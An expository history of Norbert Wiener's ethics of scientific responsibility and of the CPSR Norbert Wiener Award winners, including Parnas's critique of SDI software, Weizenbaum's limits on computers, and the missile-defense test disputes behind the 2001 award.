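# Awards and conferences named for Norbert Wiener's ethics: Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and the IEEE

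## What Wiener said scientists and engineers are responsible for

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 and founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he worked on a mathematical theory of prediction meant to make anti-aircraft fire more effective. From the end of the war until his death, he argued publicly that scientists are responsible for how others use their work. Two organizations later honored him for that argument. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US membership group that operated from 1981 to 2013, named an award for him in 1987. The Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), a part of the engineers' association IEEE that studies technology's effects on society, later took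 over the award, and the IEEE held a conference on him in 2014.

Wiener might not have welcomed the award. In the introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Steve Heims, a physicist who wrote a book about him, says Wiener was suspicious of scientific prizes. Wiener resigned from the National Academy of Sciences after his election because he feared membership would corrupt his independence. Heims also recounts Wiener's disagreement with the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, whom Heims calls his mentor. Hardy had written in 1940 that real mathematics is harmless and has no effect on war. Wiener called this "pure escapism", since number theory already had uses in electrical engineering. His ethics start from the view that a mathematician's innocent motives do not stop the work from changing society.

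### Refusal of weapons work

A research scientist who worked on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a paper he had written during the war for the government's National Defense Research Committee. Wiener declined in a letter that the Atlantic Monthly printed as *A Scientist Rebels* (January 1947).

By custom, scholars gave scientific information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener thought that this custom was no longer innocent after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He thought the only practical use of guided missiles was "to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", and that they gave civilians at home no protection. He therefore did not expect to publish any future work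 that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

Wiener's refusal to send the paper depends heavily on his judgment about missiles. Someone who thought missiles could deter an attack might accept everything he wrote about responsibility and still send it.

In the same letter, Wiener attacked the military's wartime limits on talk among scientists, which he thought would make scientists totally irresponsible if they continued in peacetime. He was claiming a say in censorship, not defending secrecy as such: "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." He sent the letter to other scientists so they could make their own decisions, and he did not propose a ban or a collective strike.

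Wiener knew that his refusal stopped nothing, because the company could get the paper from the government. He could "only protest pro forma". Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist paper Labor Action, called the refusal honorable but of limited utility, and thought critics with lower moral standards and better logic had attacked it successfully. In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener added an argument that does not depend on one scientist's conscience. He wrote that the one atomic secret worth keeping had been that a bomb was possible at all. Once scientists know that a problem has an answer, they are halfway to it, and rivals will follow within a few years. He concluded that in the long run there is "no distinction between arming ourselves and arming ...".

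Ronald Kline, a historian of engineering at Cornell, has argued that the stance deprived Wiener of acclaim he might otherwise have had. SSIT's IEEE Technology and Society Magazine summarized his account in 2017. Wiener took no grants from the Defense Department. In the 1950s American cybernetics was based in two military-funded laboratories, one at MIT and one at the University of Illinois, and MIT picked Jerome Wiesner to head its new cybernetics unit. Heims adds that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues were offended or embarrassed by his views and took him seriously only as a mathematician, though Albert Einstein thought his attitude to the military exemplary. Wiener lost money and the leadership of the field he had founded, but he kept his chair at MIT, which was deeply involved in military research, and received the National Medal of Science in 1964.

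### Duty to inform the public

In a passage from the introduction to *Cybernetics*, since reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener discussed what the founders of the field should do about it as a whole. He wrote that they could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". They could not suppress it, because "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers" would develop it anyway. The best they could do was to make sure that a large public understood where the work was heading, and to limit their own research to fields remote from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. Some people hoped that the field would do more to improve the understanding of society than to concentrate power, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

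Wiener's admission that nobody can stop the underlying science is in some tension with his letter of January 1947, in which he withheld a paper. A person can consistently admit this and still refuse to help with a missile, but the admission means that scientists' responsibility is mostly to speak out rather than keep quiet. Wiener described this change in his 1956 autobiography, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine quotes. He decided to turn from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity", and to tell everyone about the possibilities and dangers of the new developments.

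*The Human Use of Human Beings* was his attempt to do so for general readers. Its chapter "Role of the Intellectual and the Scientist" contains no list of duties, at least in the 1954 revision. Wiener argues in it that a society's welfare depends on sound channels of internal communication, and that these channels were failing. Small presses had once given almost anyone a hearing, but rising costs had since turned newspapers into "the art of saying less and less to more and more". Universities made things worse by training people to write for a degree when they had nothing to communicate. The chapter bears on the duty to inform because a warning needs an open channel and a speaker with something to say.

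Wiener is harsher in the preceding chapter. He wrote that the public itself was demanding military secrecy, like a patient who wishes "not to learn of the progress of its own disease". He also warned administrators who bought off scientists' scruples that "a conscience which has been bought once will be bought twice". According to Heims, the first edition was even blunter, and the revision made the book more philosophical and less political.

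### Concern for workers

Labor leaders were among the first people Wiener tried to warn. In the 1948 introduction, he argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, since no laborer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the brain in the same way, at least for simple and routine decisions. Once it was complete, the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". His answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling. He took this argument to one or two senior people in the CIO, the federation of industrial unions, who listened with sympathy but could go no further. He concluded that union officers knew wages and shop disputes well but were unprepared for questions about the existence of labor itself.

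Wiener (1949) tried again on August 13, 1949, in a letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. He explained that a leading industrial corporation had asked him for advice about automatic control machinery. He knew he would recommend a small, cheap, fast computer that takes readings from instruments, drives the machinery and checks the results through its own sensors. He thought this would lead to the factory without employees. He guessed that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years, or large-scale unemployment within two if a war sped up the work.

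Wiener had turned the company down "unconditionally". This extended his refusal from weapons to civilian industry, but he saw at once that it had the same weakness: other people would soon have the same ideas, so a negative attitude was "manifestly not enough". He therefore offered to help Reuther with either of two policies. The union could start producing such machines itself and secure the profits for an organization dedicated to labor, or it could try to suppress the ideas altogether. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for an honest and liberal industrial group, and he admitted he knew of none strong enough to keep control of the results. The Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009), an archive record, lists correspondence between the two men from 1949 to 1952.

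Wiener made his public forecast in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and argued that anyone competing with it must accept the economic conditions of slave labor. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He softened this a little in the revised edition, writing that he had attended two large meetings with business managers, found many of them aware of the dangers, and no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic".

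Wiener's forecast that automation would cause unemployment was partly right. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a post on a discussion forum, quotes an account in which more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs in a first wave of automation that began in the 1960s. The post also notes that Wiener's approaches to organized labor never led to the joint planning he wanted, and that over longer periods automation does not seem to have raised overall unemployment nearly as much as he feared.

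### Warning about machine purposes

In Wiener's writings on weapons and jobs, the danger comes from people who use machines for bad or selfish ends. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered a case in which the machine's owner means well. He adapted the paper, published in *Science*, from a December 1959 lecture.

Wiener begins by entirely rejecting the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He grants that we may eventually understand any machine we build. But a machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and by then criticism comes too late to prevent anything.

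Learning makes this worse, and Wiener's example is a checkers program. A simple program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program periodically reviews its past games, looks for the weights that best separate its wins from its losses and draws, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could beat their programmers, though they were still clumsy in the endgame. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and could not foresee the tactics those weights would produce.

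Wiener thought it likely that militaries would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them. It would have to learn from war games, in which people write the rules for winning. If those rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" even if the country does not survive.

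Wiener argues that people cannot rely on switching a machine off, because human control works by feedback and a switch is useless to someone who does not know in time that he should use it. He compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Another example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

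The same thing happens in old stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets exactly that, as a company's consolation for his son's death in the factory machinery. Wiener expected similar results wherever two agencies foreign to each other work toward a common purpose that one has not fully conveyed to the other. If we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we have to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what we actually want, and not just something that looks like it. The argument depends on both the machine's speed and the wrong purpose, because the owner of a slow machine would notice the bottles piling up and correct the order, and speed would do no harm if the purpose were right.

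People and fast machines fit together badly because they work on different time scales, and Wiener observes that the individual scientist has the same problem in reverse. Science moves so slowly that 50 years of it are like a day in a person's life, and a scientist sees only a small part of it. Even a scientist who believes that science serves good human ends must therefore keep that belief under "continual scanning and re-evaluation", which Wiener admits is only partly possible. Nor can we assume that rushing to use new powers is better. Wiener bases this professional responsibility and the paper's better-known warning about machines on the same point about control, that whoever steers a process has to keep checking where it is going.

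Near the end of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had already warned against handing responsibility to machines. He wrote that a machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, while one that can learn need not decide as we would. Leaving responsibility to either kind, he said, casts it "to the winds". He applied this to organizations too, because he considered a corporation or an army that uses people as cogs to be a machine.

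*God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, restates the warning as a demand on people. Wiener ties the evaluation of human purposes to ethics and the normative side of religion, so choosing the goal is more than an engineering task. He wrote that machines may help us, but only "at the cost of supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019). He thought anyone hoping to lie in a hammock while robot slaves did the work would be disappointed.

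### Whether Wiener founded computer ethics

The philosopher Terrell Bynum (2000), in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, argues that Wiener founded computer ethics in the 1940s and that *The Human Use of Human Beings* laid its foundation. He finds in the book an account of the purpose of human life, a method for applied ethics and four principles of justice. The principles are the freedom to develop one's full human possibilities, equality, good will toward all people, and no more state compulsion than a community needs.

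All of this is in the book, but Bynum put some of it together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, he gives the principles their names and reconstructs the method from how Wiener argues, with help from a description that the philosopher James Moor published in 1985. He also concedes that Wiener apparently did not see himself as creating a branch of ethics.

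The more serious objection is that computer ethics developed without drawing on Wiener's work. Bynum himself says the field lay nearly undeveloped until the mid-1960s, when computer crime and government invasions of privacy revived interest in it. Walter Maner, who proposed "computer ethics" as a field in 1976 after noticing how computers complicated the cases in his medical ethics course, did not know Wiener's work on the subject. In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, Maner later remarked that Wiener would be pleased to see his work "bearing late fruit". Bynum has a good case for calling Wiener the founder if that means the first person to set out a subject's problems, but not if it means someone whose work the later field built on.

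Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, gives Wiener a smaller role, as someone who warned early, and dates digital ethics as a discipline to after 1980. He also points out that professional ethics for engineers is older than computing. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers, a forerunner of the IEEE, adopted its first principles of professional conduct in 1912, when Wiener was seventeen.

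## The first CPSR awards: David Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum

CPSR began in 1981 among computer scientists who worried about the role of computers in nuclear weapons systems. American warning systems had recently falsely reported Soviet attacks, because of a training tape in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980. Peter Neumann, the moderator of an online forum on computer risks, recalled in a preface to Schuler's *CPSR dissolution* (2013) that the computer engineer Severo Ornstein created the group. Stanford University's *Terry Winograd* lists Winograd, a computer scientist there, as a founding member and past president. Two military programs of 1983 added to CPSR's concerns. The Strategic Computing Initiative paid for research on artificial intelligence (AI) for uses such as self-driving vehicles and battle management. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", aimed to shoot down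 nuclear missiles in flight.

CPSR first presented the Norbert Wiener Award for Social and Professional Responsibility in 1987, at MIT. The speech introducing it, which a publisher lists as *Versions of the Tasks Set*, described the place as fitting because MIT had been Wiener's intellectual home for more than forty years. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who won the award in 2008, posted CPSR's account of its aims on his blog under the title *Norbert Wiener Award* (Schneier, 2008). CPSR wanted to honor people who "recognize the importance of a science-educated public" and take a broad view of computing's social issues. When it announced the 2008 award, CPSR (2008) said Wiener was among the first to examine the social and political consequences of computing and worked hard to make the technology understandable.

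These aims are closest to Wiener's concern with the duty to inform the public. Someone could meet them without refusing weapons work, and the first winner had done military research for years. Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist who helped design the standard for email attachments, later wrote an essay on the award titled "A Fitting Legacy for the First Cyber-Activist", which IEEE SSIT's *Norbert Wiener Award* page links to. The label suits Wiener, who published his refusal in a magazine and wrote to a union president, though he mostly acted alone and CPSR was an attempt to act together.

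### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust the SDI software

David Parnas, the 1987 winner, was a software researcher best known for "information hiding", the principle of dividing a program into parts so that people working on one part need not know the inner details of the others. His *Curriculum Vitae* shows that he consulted for the US Naval Research Laboratory from 1972 and headed its software engineering research section half-time from 1979 to 1982. In May 1985 the Pentagon's SDI office asked him to join an advisory panel on battle-management computing at $1,000 a day, as Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI*. The office asked nine scientists in all, according to Mohr (1985) in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. Parnas wrote in a German article, *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (1987) ("Why I am not working on SDI"), that officials had described the program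 to him as a way out of the arms race. He resigned on June 28, 1985, and sent eight short essays with his letter.

The panel's report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), describes the task. A missile is easiest to hit in the few minutes while its rockets burn. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Once they re-enter the atmosphere, there may be only 40 seconds left to stop them. Software would have to detect the launches, track the objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked.

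Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, begins by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Continuous functions describe most of what older branches of engineering build, so a small change in input causes a small change in output. An engineer who keeps each component within its normal range can therefore rule out surprises. Digital hardware lacks this continuity, but it repeats the same small circuits many times, and engineers can test one circuit exhaustively. Software has no continuity, little repetition, and far more possible states than anyone can test. People can still use it because programmers work by trial and error, releasing programs that contain mistakes and correcting them as they turn up. Parnas argues that SDI would remove the conditions this method depends on.

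Programmers would not know what the software had to do. Fire-control software relies on assumptions about the enemy's weapons to recognize targets, decide how often to sample its sensors and filter out noise. The Soviet Union could change some of its weapons' characteristics on the day of battle. It could also attack the network itself, so nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and computers would still be working. Engineers can build software that keeps working when parts fail, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions, none of which SDI met: engineers could predict the likely failures, components failed rarely and independently, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

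Nor could anyone test the software realistically. Even a minor change to the software in a military aircraft requires extensive ground tests and then flights that closely simulate battle, and errors still show up in combat. Only a nuclear war could test a missile shield under real conditions. In 1960, Wiener had seen the same difficulty with learning machines.

Parnas also thought military software became reliable only through fixes in the field. He described the Navy flying programmers out to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. SDI's software would be used in only one war, which would last minutes and leave no time for a corrected version.

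Parnas concluded that the country could never "believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", even if the system happened to work. President Reagan had promised to end the fear of nuclear weapons, but Parnas argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) that a country that does not trust its missile defense cannot give up deterrence.

Most of the remaining essays address the hope that better methods would solve the problem. Parnas had invented some of those methods. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to demonstrate them by writing a second version of a real Navy program. They expected the project to take two to four years, and it was still going in 1985. He reported that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and that they worked best for people who had built a similar system before. His team struggled even to isolate the mathematical model of the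 earth's shape from the rest of the program, because nobody had done that before. For SDI there was no earlier system to learn from. Parnas wrote that he could not do the job even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

Parnas was no more hopeful about the other techniques. The rule-based AI of the time copied the rules of thumb of human experts, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Automatic programming, in which a computer writes a program from a specification, and verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, both require a specification that people can trust. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, but his main objection was that a proof would not show whether the specification itself was right. This is close to Wiener's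 warning about the purpose put into a machine.

### The case for a decentralized design

The panel that Parnas had left reported in December 1985 as the Eastport Study Group and reached the opposite conclusion. It thought the necessary software was within reach of technologies that "could be developed within the next several years". But it accepted that the software would contain errors and that nobody could run a full-scale test short of war, and it did not expect AI, automatic programming or verification to be sufficient. It also judged that the contractors' designs it had seen were not feasible, because the contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an addition worth less than five percent of the cost.

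The panel proposed changing the design of the whole system. The contractors had closely followed an earlier government study, whose model was a system where every sensor and weapon has all the information relevant to it. The panel preferred satellites organized into "battle groups" that could act largely on their own under a central command. It found that tight coordination, for example to stop two platforms from shooting at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 percent in some cases. Giving up that gain would make the software simpler and the system easier to test in parts.

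The panel supported this with an analogy to offensive missiles, which nobody has tested all at once either. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can use that rate to predict the result of a large attack, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If battle groups are equally independent, tests of a few groups show how well all of them would perform. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also argued that many small computers with separate software would be less vulnerable to catastrophic failure than one central system.

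This is a good answer to the problem of complexity and a partial answer to the problem of testing, but it does much less about the enemy. Missiles fail independently when the causes are local, such as a bad part, but battle groups whose software makes the same assumptions about decoys would share their mistakes. A decoy that fooled one group might fool them all, and successful tests against other decoys would not reveal this, no matter how many were run. The panel gave diversity as a second reason to trust the offensive forces, since the Soviet Union could not defeat land missiles, submarines and bombers with one countermeasure. It did not show that the defense would be equally diverse. It also asked how far designers should consider attacks on the defense system itself, but treated this question as beyond its expertise.

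The panel was also defending a more modest goal than Reagan's. It expected early deployments to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, not to be nearly perfect. An untested shield might create that doubt, so Parnas's argument has little force against this goal. But achieving it would not make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", as Reagan had asked.

In 1985, CPSR sponsored a debate at MIT on whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. Parnas and Weizenbaum argued against Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, and Charles Seitz, another member. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) built a course for engineering students around a recording of the debate. When Cohen cited the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software, Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch, but the president cannot call Moscow to delay a nuclear war. Bowyer sums up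 the debate, with some simplification, as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". He thinks Parnas was essentially right.

Parnas had said his argument did not depend on the size of the software, but Bowyer also noticed that most people who accept the argument still think a defense against a few missiles from a small country might work, even though that country's decoys are just as unknown. His explanation is that designers could give a small system so much spare capacity that some failures would not matter. If that is right, the scale of the attack matters more than Parnas allowed.

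John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in a draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas could have agreed, because his objection was that nobody had a trustworthy specification to verify the program against.

### What Parnas thought professionals owe

Parnas kept his 1985 essays away from politics. He wrote that he had not objected to defense research before and that his conclusions came from the peculiarities of this project. He did raise one "moral issue". Several people had told him they knew the software could not be built, but that the project should continue because it might pay for good research. Parnas asked whether this was honest toward the public, which was paying because of the hope the program offered. He said he was no expert on moral questions and offered no answer, but he pointed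 out that every member of the panel stood to profit if the program continued.

In *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*, Parnas argued that professionals are responsible for their own actions and cannot leave their decisions to an outside authority. They must put some effort into deciding whether a task benefits society, and solve the real problem instead of just satisfying a supervisor. By this standard, an adviser who takes a daily fee to work on a system he believes is impossible does wrong, even if the research is good and the client is happy.

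Parnas's account leaves more room for military work than Wiener's did. Wiener would not hand over a paper, while Parnas joined the panel, studied the problem, told his client that the project would fail, and then told the public in essays written for non-programmers. *Professional Responsibility*, an anonymous C2 Wiki entry, credits him with the view that ethical people should work on projects with unethical aspects to influence them and inform the public. That is nearly the reverse of Wiener's position in 1947, though the entry is weak evidence of what Parnas thought.

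Later professional codes support what Parnas did. Bowyer cites the software engineering code of the two main American computing societies, under which engineers should report to their client or employer if they think a project is likely to fail. He adds that Parnas was not a typical whistle-blower, because the affair may have raised his professional standing, while others often suffer badly for speaking out.

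### Weizenbaum and the tasks computers should not have

CPSR gave its second award, in 1988, to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Terry Winograd gave the award speech, according to a comment on Grand Text Auto's *Joseph Weizenbaum, 85* (2008). Weizenbaum had become famous in the mid-1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Weizenbaum* (1995), ELIZA appeared to understand users by picking out keywords in what they typed and turning them into stock questions.

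ELIZA was simple, and the reactions to it shocked Weizenbaum. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists three: people wanted to talk to it in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed it had solved natural language understanding. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008), an obituary in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, these experiences led him to think about the philosophical implications of AI and later to criticize it.

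Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes what computers can do from what people should let them do. He contrasted deciding, which a program can do by calculation, with choosing, which requires judgment that a person forms by living a human life. He allowed that a computer might reach correct verdicts in court or diagnoses in psychiatry, but on grounds that no human being should accept, because it had never been in the position of a defendant or a patient. He therefore opposed using computers in place of people wherever the work depends on respect, understanding or love. Unless a use met a pressing need, he also opposed it if it could have irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee.

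Weizenbaum also argued that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument is weaker because, like Parnas's, it depends on what people can't do yet, and better machines could overturn it. His argument about grounds does not have that weakness, but it requires readers to agree that a person's understanding is part of what a patient or defendant is owed. That is easier to accept for a court, which has to justify itself to the person it punishes, than for therapy, where a patient with no other help may care mainly about feeling better. McCarthy attacked the whole book in a 1976 review, *An Unreasonable Book*, and complained that vehement, vague moralizing invites authoritarian abuse.

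Weizenbaum thought arms were sometimes necessary, according to INSEIT, a society for information ethics that gives an award in his name. But he objected to the word "defense" and wanted people to say "killing" instead, so that they would be slower to turn to violence. He also criticized his AI colleagues for promising more than they delivered. Parnas similarly told the public that his own field could not supply what the government was buying.

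### Which objection is closer to Wiener's letter

Parnas and Weizenbaum were on the same side in the MIT debate, but they would have disagreed about a missile shield that engineers could show to be reliable. Parnas's 1985 objection would no longer have applied, and he called Reagan's goal "laudable" in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*. Weizenbaum's kind of objection still applies when a machine works well, and if anything becomes more urgent, because people have more reason to hand their judgment over to it.

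Wiener's 1947 letter is closer to Weizenbaum's position than to Parnas's. A more accurate missile would not have changed Wiener's mind, because he objected mainly to using it and to the people who would control it. Only his doubt that missiles protected anyone at home was a practical judgment like Parnas's. Unlike Wiener's objection to the people in control, Weizenbaum's limits on computers would apply even if those people were wise and decent.

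Parnas was closer to Wiener in his actions. He gave up his place on the panel and published his reasons so that others could judge them. Unlike Wiener's letter, his argument was one that a supporter of nuclear weapons could not dismiss as politics, but it gave no reason to refuse a weapon that works. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as president of the Canadian group Science for Peace from 1990 to 1993, so he may have cared about more than he argued in 1985, or his views may have changed.

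## The CPSR award from 1989 to 2013: privacy, access and the internet

After Parnas and Weizenbaum, CPSR gave the Wiener Award 19 more times, every year from 1989 to 2005 and then only in 2008 and 2013. SSIT lists the winners without CPSR's reasons, so the table sorts most winners by the work they were best known for.

| Cause | Awards | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, encryption and online civil liberties | 5 | Phil Zimmermann (1996), Marc Rotenberg (2000), Mitch Kapor (2003), Barry Steinhardt (2004), Bruce Schneier (2008) |
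| Weapons | 4 | Daniel McCracken (1989), Severo Ornstein and Laura Gould (1991), Nira Schwartz and Theodore Postol (2001), Gary Chapman (2013) |
| Access to computing | 3 | Institute for Global Communications (1993), Antonia Stone (1994), Tom Grundner (1995) |
| Internet governance and open software | 3 | Internet Engineering Task Force (1998), the free software and open source movements (1999), Karl Auerbach (2002) |
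| Workers' part in design | 1 | Kristen Nygaard (1990) |
| Computer risks | 1 | Peter Neumann (1997) |
| Hard to place | 2 | Barbara Simons (1992), Douglas Engelbart (2005) |

Some of these placements are debatable. Kapor co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, but by 2003 he was also funding open-source software. Chapman worked on public access to the internet as well as on weapons. Simons worked on many areas of computing policy, and Engelbart is famous mainly as the inventor of the mouse.

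CPSR continued to honor work on weapons, but it gave no award for such work between 1991 and 2001. In the middle of that period, it honored three efforts to bring computers to more people: a network provider for peace and environmental groups, Stone's public computer center in Harlem, and Grundner's free community network in Cleveland.

Nygaard, a Norwegian computer scientist, is the only recipient whose work clearly continued Wiener's concern for workers. He helped a metalworkers' union learn enough about new technology to bargain over it, roughly the help Wiener had offered Reuther in 1949.

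### Encryption, computer risks and open standards

Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient holds the private key that unlocks it, so two people can write to each other securely without first agreeing on a secret. When it announced the award, CPSR (1996) said that PGP brought privacy issues to public attention because it gave ordinary people a protection that previously only governments and large corporations had.

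Zimmermann argued that computers made mass surveillance practical. A government that wanted to read paper mail had to steam open envelopes one by one, which he compared to fishing with a hook and line. The labor this took had protected most people from spying. With email, a computer could scan everyone's messages for words such as "revolution", which he called "driftnet fishing".

Phil Zimmermann released PGP for free in June 1991. At the time, the United States regulated exports of strong encryption as munitions, and after PGP spread abroad, the Customs Service investigated him for three years. The government closed the case without charges in January 1996, seven months before CPSR announced the award.

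Wiener had made the opposite choice in 1947, when he refused to send his wartime paper to a missile researcher. Zimmermann gave his program away, and its spread made it very hard to suppress. Both relied on the fact that nobody can take back knowledge once it is released. They chose differently because Wiener thought missiles could only hurt people, while Zimmermann thought encryption would protect them. Zimmermann's judgment is disputable because criminals can use encryption too. CPSR mentioned police and intelligence agencies only as opponents of encryption, which falls short of Wiener's view that experts should explain the harm a technology may do.

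Neumann received the award on October 4, 1997. In *Notes for remarks on receiving the CPSR Norbert Wiener Award*, he described the work he had done besides cataloging computer failures. He had studied the use of computers in elections, advised the tax authorities on privacy, and written a report with ten others, including Schneier, on the risks of giving the government a way to recover encryption keys. He had also worked with CPSR colleagues and the American Civil Liberties Union to review the FBI's plans for its national crime database, and he thought the review had helped make the agency "back off on some of their more offensive plans".

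Neumann then read out five passages from the 1950 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*:

- Machines matter less than valuing people for their own sake and employing them as human beings, not as "second-rate surrogates for possible machines of the future".
- Americans have already worn out their soil, and they must not "erode the brains of the country" too.
- If officials can buy scientists' loyalty to humanity with "sugar plums", the scientists will stay loyal to them only until somebody offers bigger ones.
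- To be alive is to take part in "a world-wide scheme of communication".
- The hour is late, and "the choice of good and evil knocks at our door".

These passages cover more of Wiener's ethics than CPSR's press releases did. The first concerns workers, and the one about sugar plums is part of Wiener's warning to administrators who buy off scientists' scruples. The last concludes the book's argument against handing decisions to machines and to organizations that work like machines. Neumann read it without that argument, so his listeners heard a general call to choose good over evil.

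In 1998 the award went to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical standards that let different networks and programs work together. According to *IETF Wins Norbert Wiener Award* (1998), a release circulated by the Internet Society (ISOC), CPSR chose it for "the extremely open and democratic process" by which it had shaped the internet. The IETF has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists, where much of the work takes place, or register for its meetings. CPSR thought this openness was under threat and had made internet governance its theme for the year.

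The award was supposed to honor a leader's "personal dedication to increasing the public awareness" of technology's consequences, but the IETF was an organization whose job was to make the internet work. Its chairman, Fred Baker, gave a practical reason for its openness: "We conduct ourselves the way we do because it works for us". Still, the choice has some basis in the views of Wiener, who rejected censorship in which he had no part and thought that a society's welfare depends on open channels of communication. But an open process can produce a harmful standard, and Wiener's ethics also require considering what the finished work will do.

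### The missile-defense test behind the 2001 award

Theodore Postol received the 2001 award for "uncovering numerous and important false claims" about missile defense, according to his MIT faculty profile. Most of the official findings on those claims came after the award.

The contractor TRW hired Schwartz, an engineer, in September 1995. She worked on software to distinguish a warhead from the decoys around it, for use in a "kill vehicle", a device meant to destroy the warhead by hitting it in space. According to *Missile Defense* (2002), a report by Congress's investigative agency, GAO, Schwartz tested a planned addition to the software based on a Kalman filter. Kalman filters, which estimate a changing quantity from noisy measurements, descend from Wiener's wartime work. In February 1996 she told TRW that the addition could not pick out the features that distinguish one object from another,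 and demanded that the company inform the Defense Department. TRW fired her in March.

In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and share any money recovered. She later added a claim that TRW had misrepresented a June 1997 flight test, in which a sensor observed a mock warhead and nine decoys with no attempt to hit them. In 2000 Postol, an MIT professor and former Navy adviser, called the analysis of that test fraudulent. The next year he said the same of a Pentagon-commissioned review of TRW's software.

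GAO found that Boeing, the main contractor, and TRW had disclosed the test's main problems, but over more than seven months. In one report they called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent", although the sensor often detected targets where there were none. In April 1998 they stated in writing that they had picked out the warhead using about a third of the signals collected. TRW had also cut down the software's reference data to match those signals. Officials said the companies had told them all this in August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of it.

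Two reviews had supported the software. Nichols Research, a Pentagon contractor, used simulated targets and gave the software perfect knowledge of what the warhead and decoys would look like. The other review, which Postol attacked, used flight data but relied on Boeing and TRW to process it. GAO concluded that neither review had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim. Nichols had found that the software depended heavily on knowing the threat in advance, which is close to Parnas's objection to SDI.

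The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that GAO had found no fraud. But the question GAO published was whether the companies had disclosed the test's key results. According to Ghosroy, the lead technical analyst on the inquiry, Representative Howard Berman had asked whether they had manipulated results, tampered with data or made false claims. In *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003), Berman said that GAO had verified many of Schwartz's allegations. He argued that a court could hear at least some of her case without endangering secrets, because GAO had based its unclassified report mainly on public documents. The court dismissed the suit anyway, in part because the Defense Department withheld classified documents.

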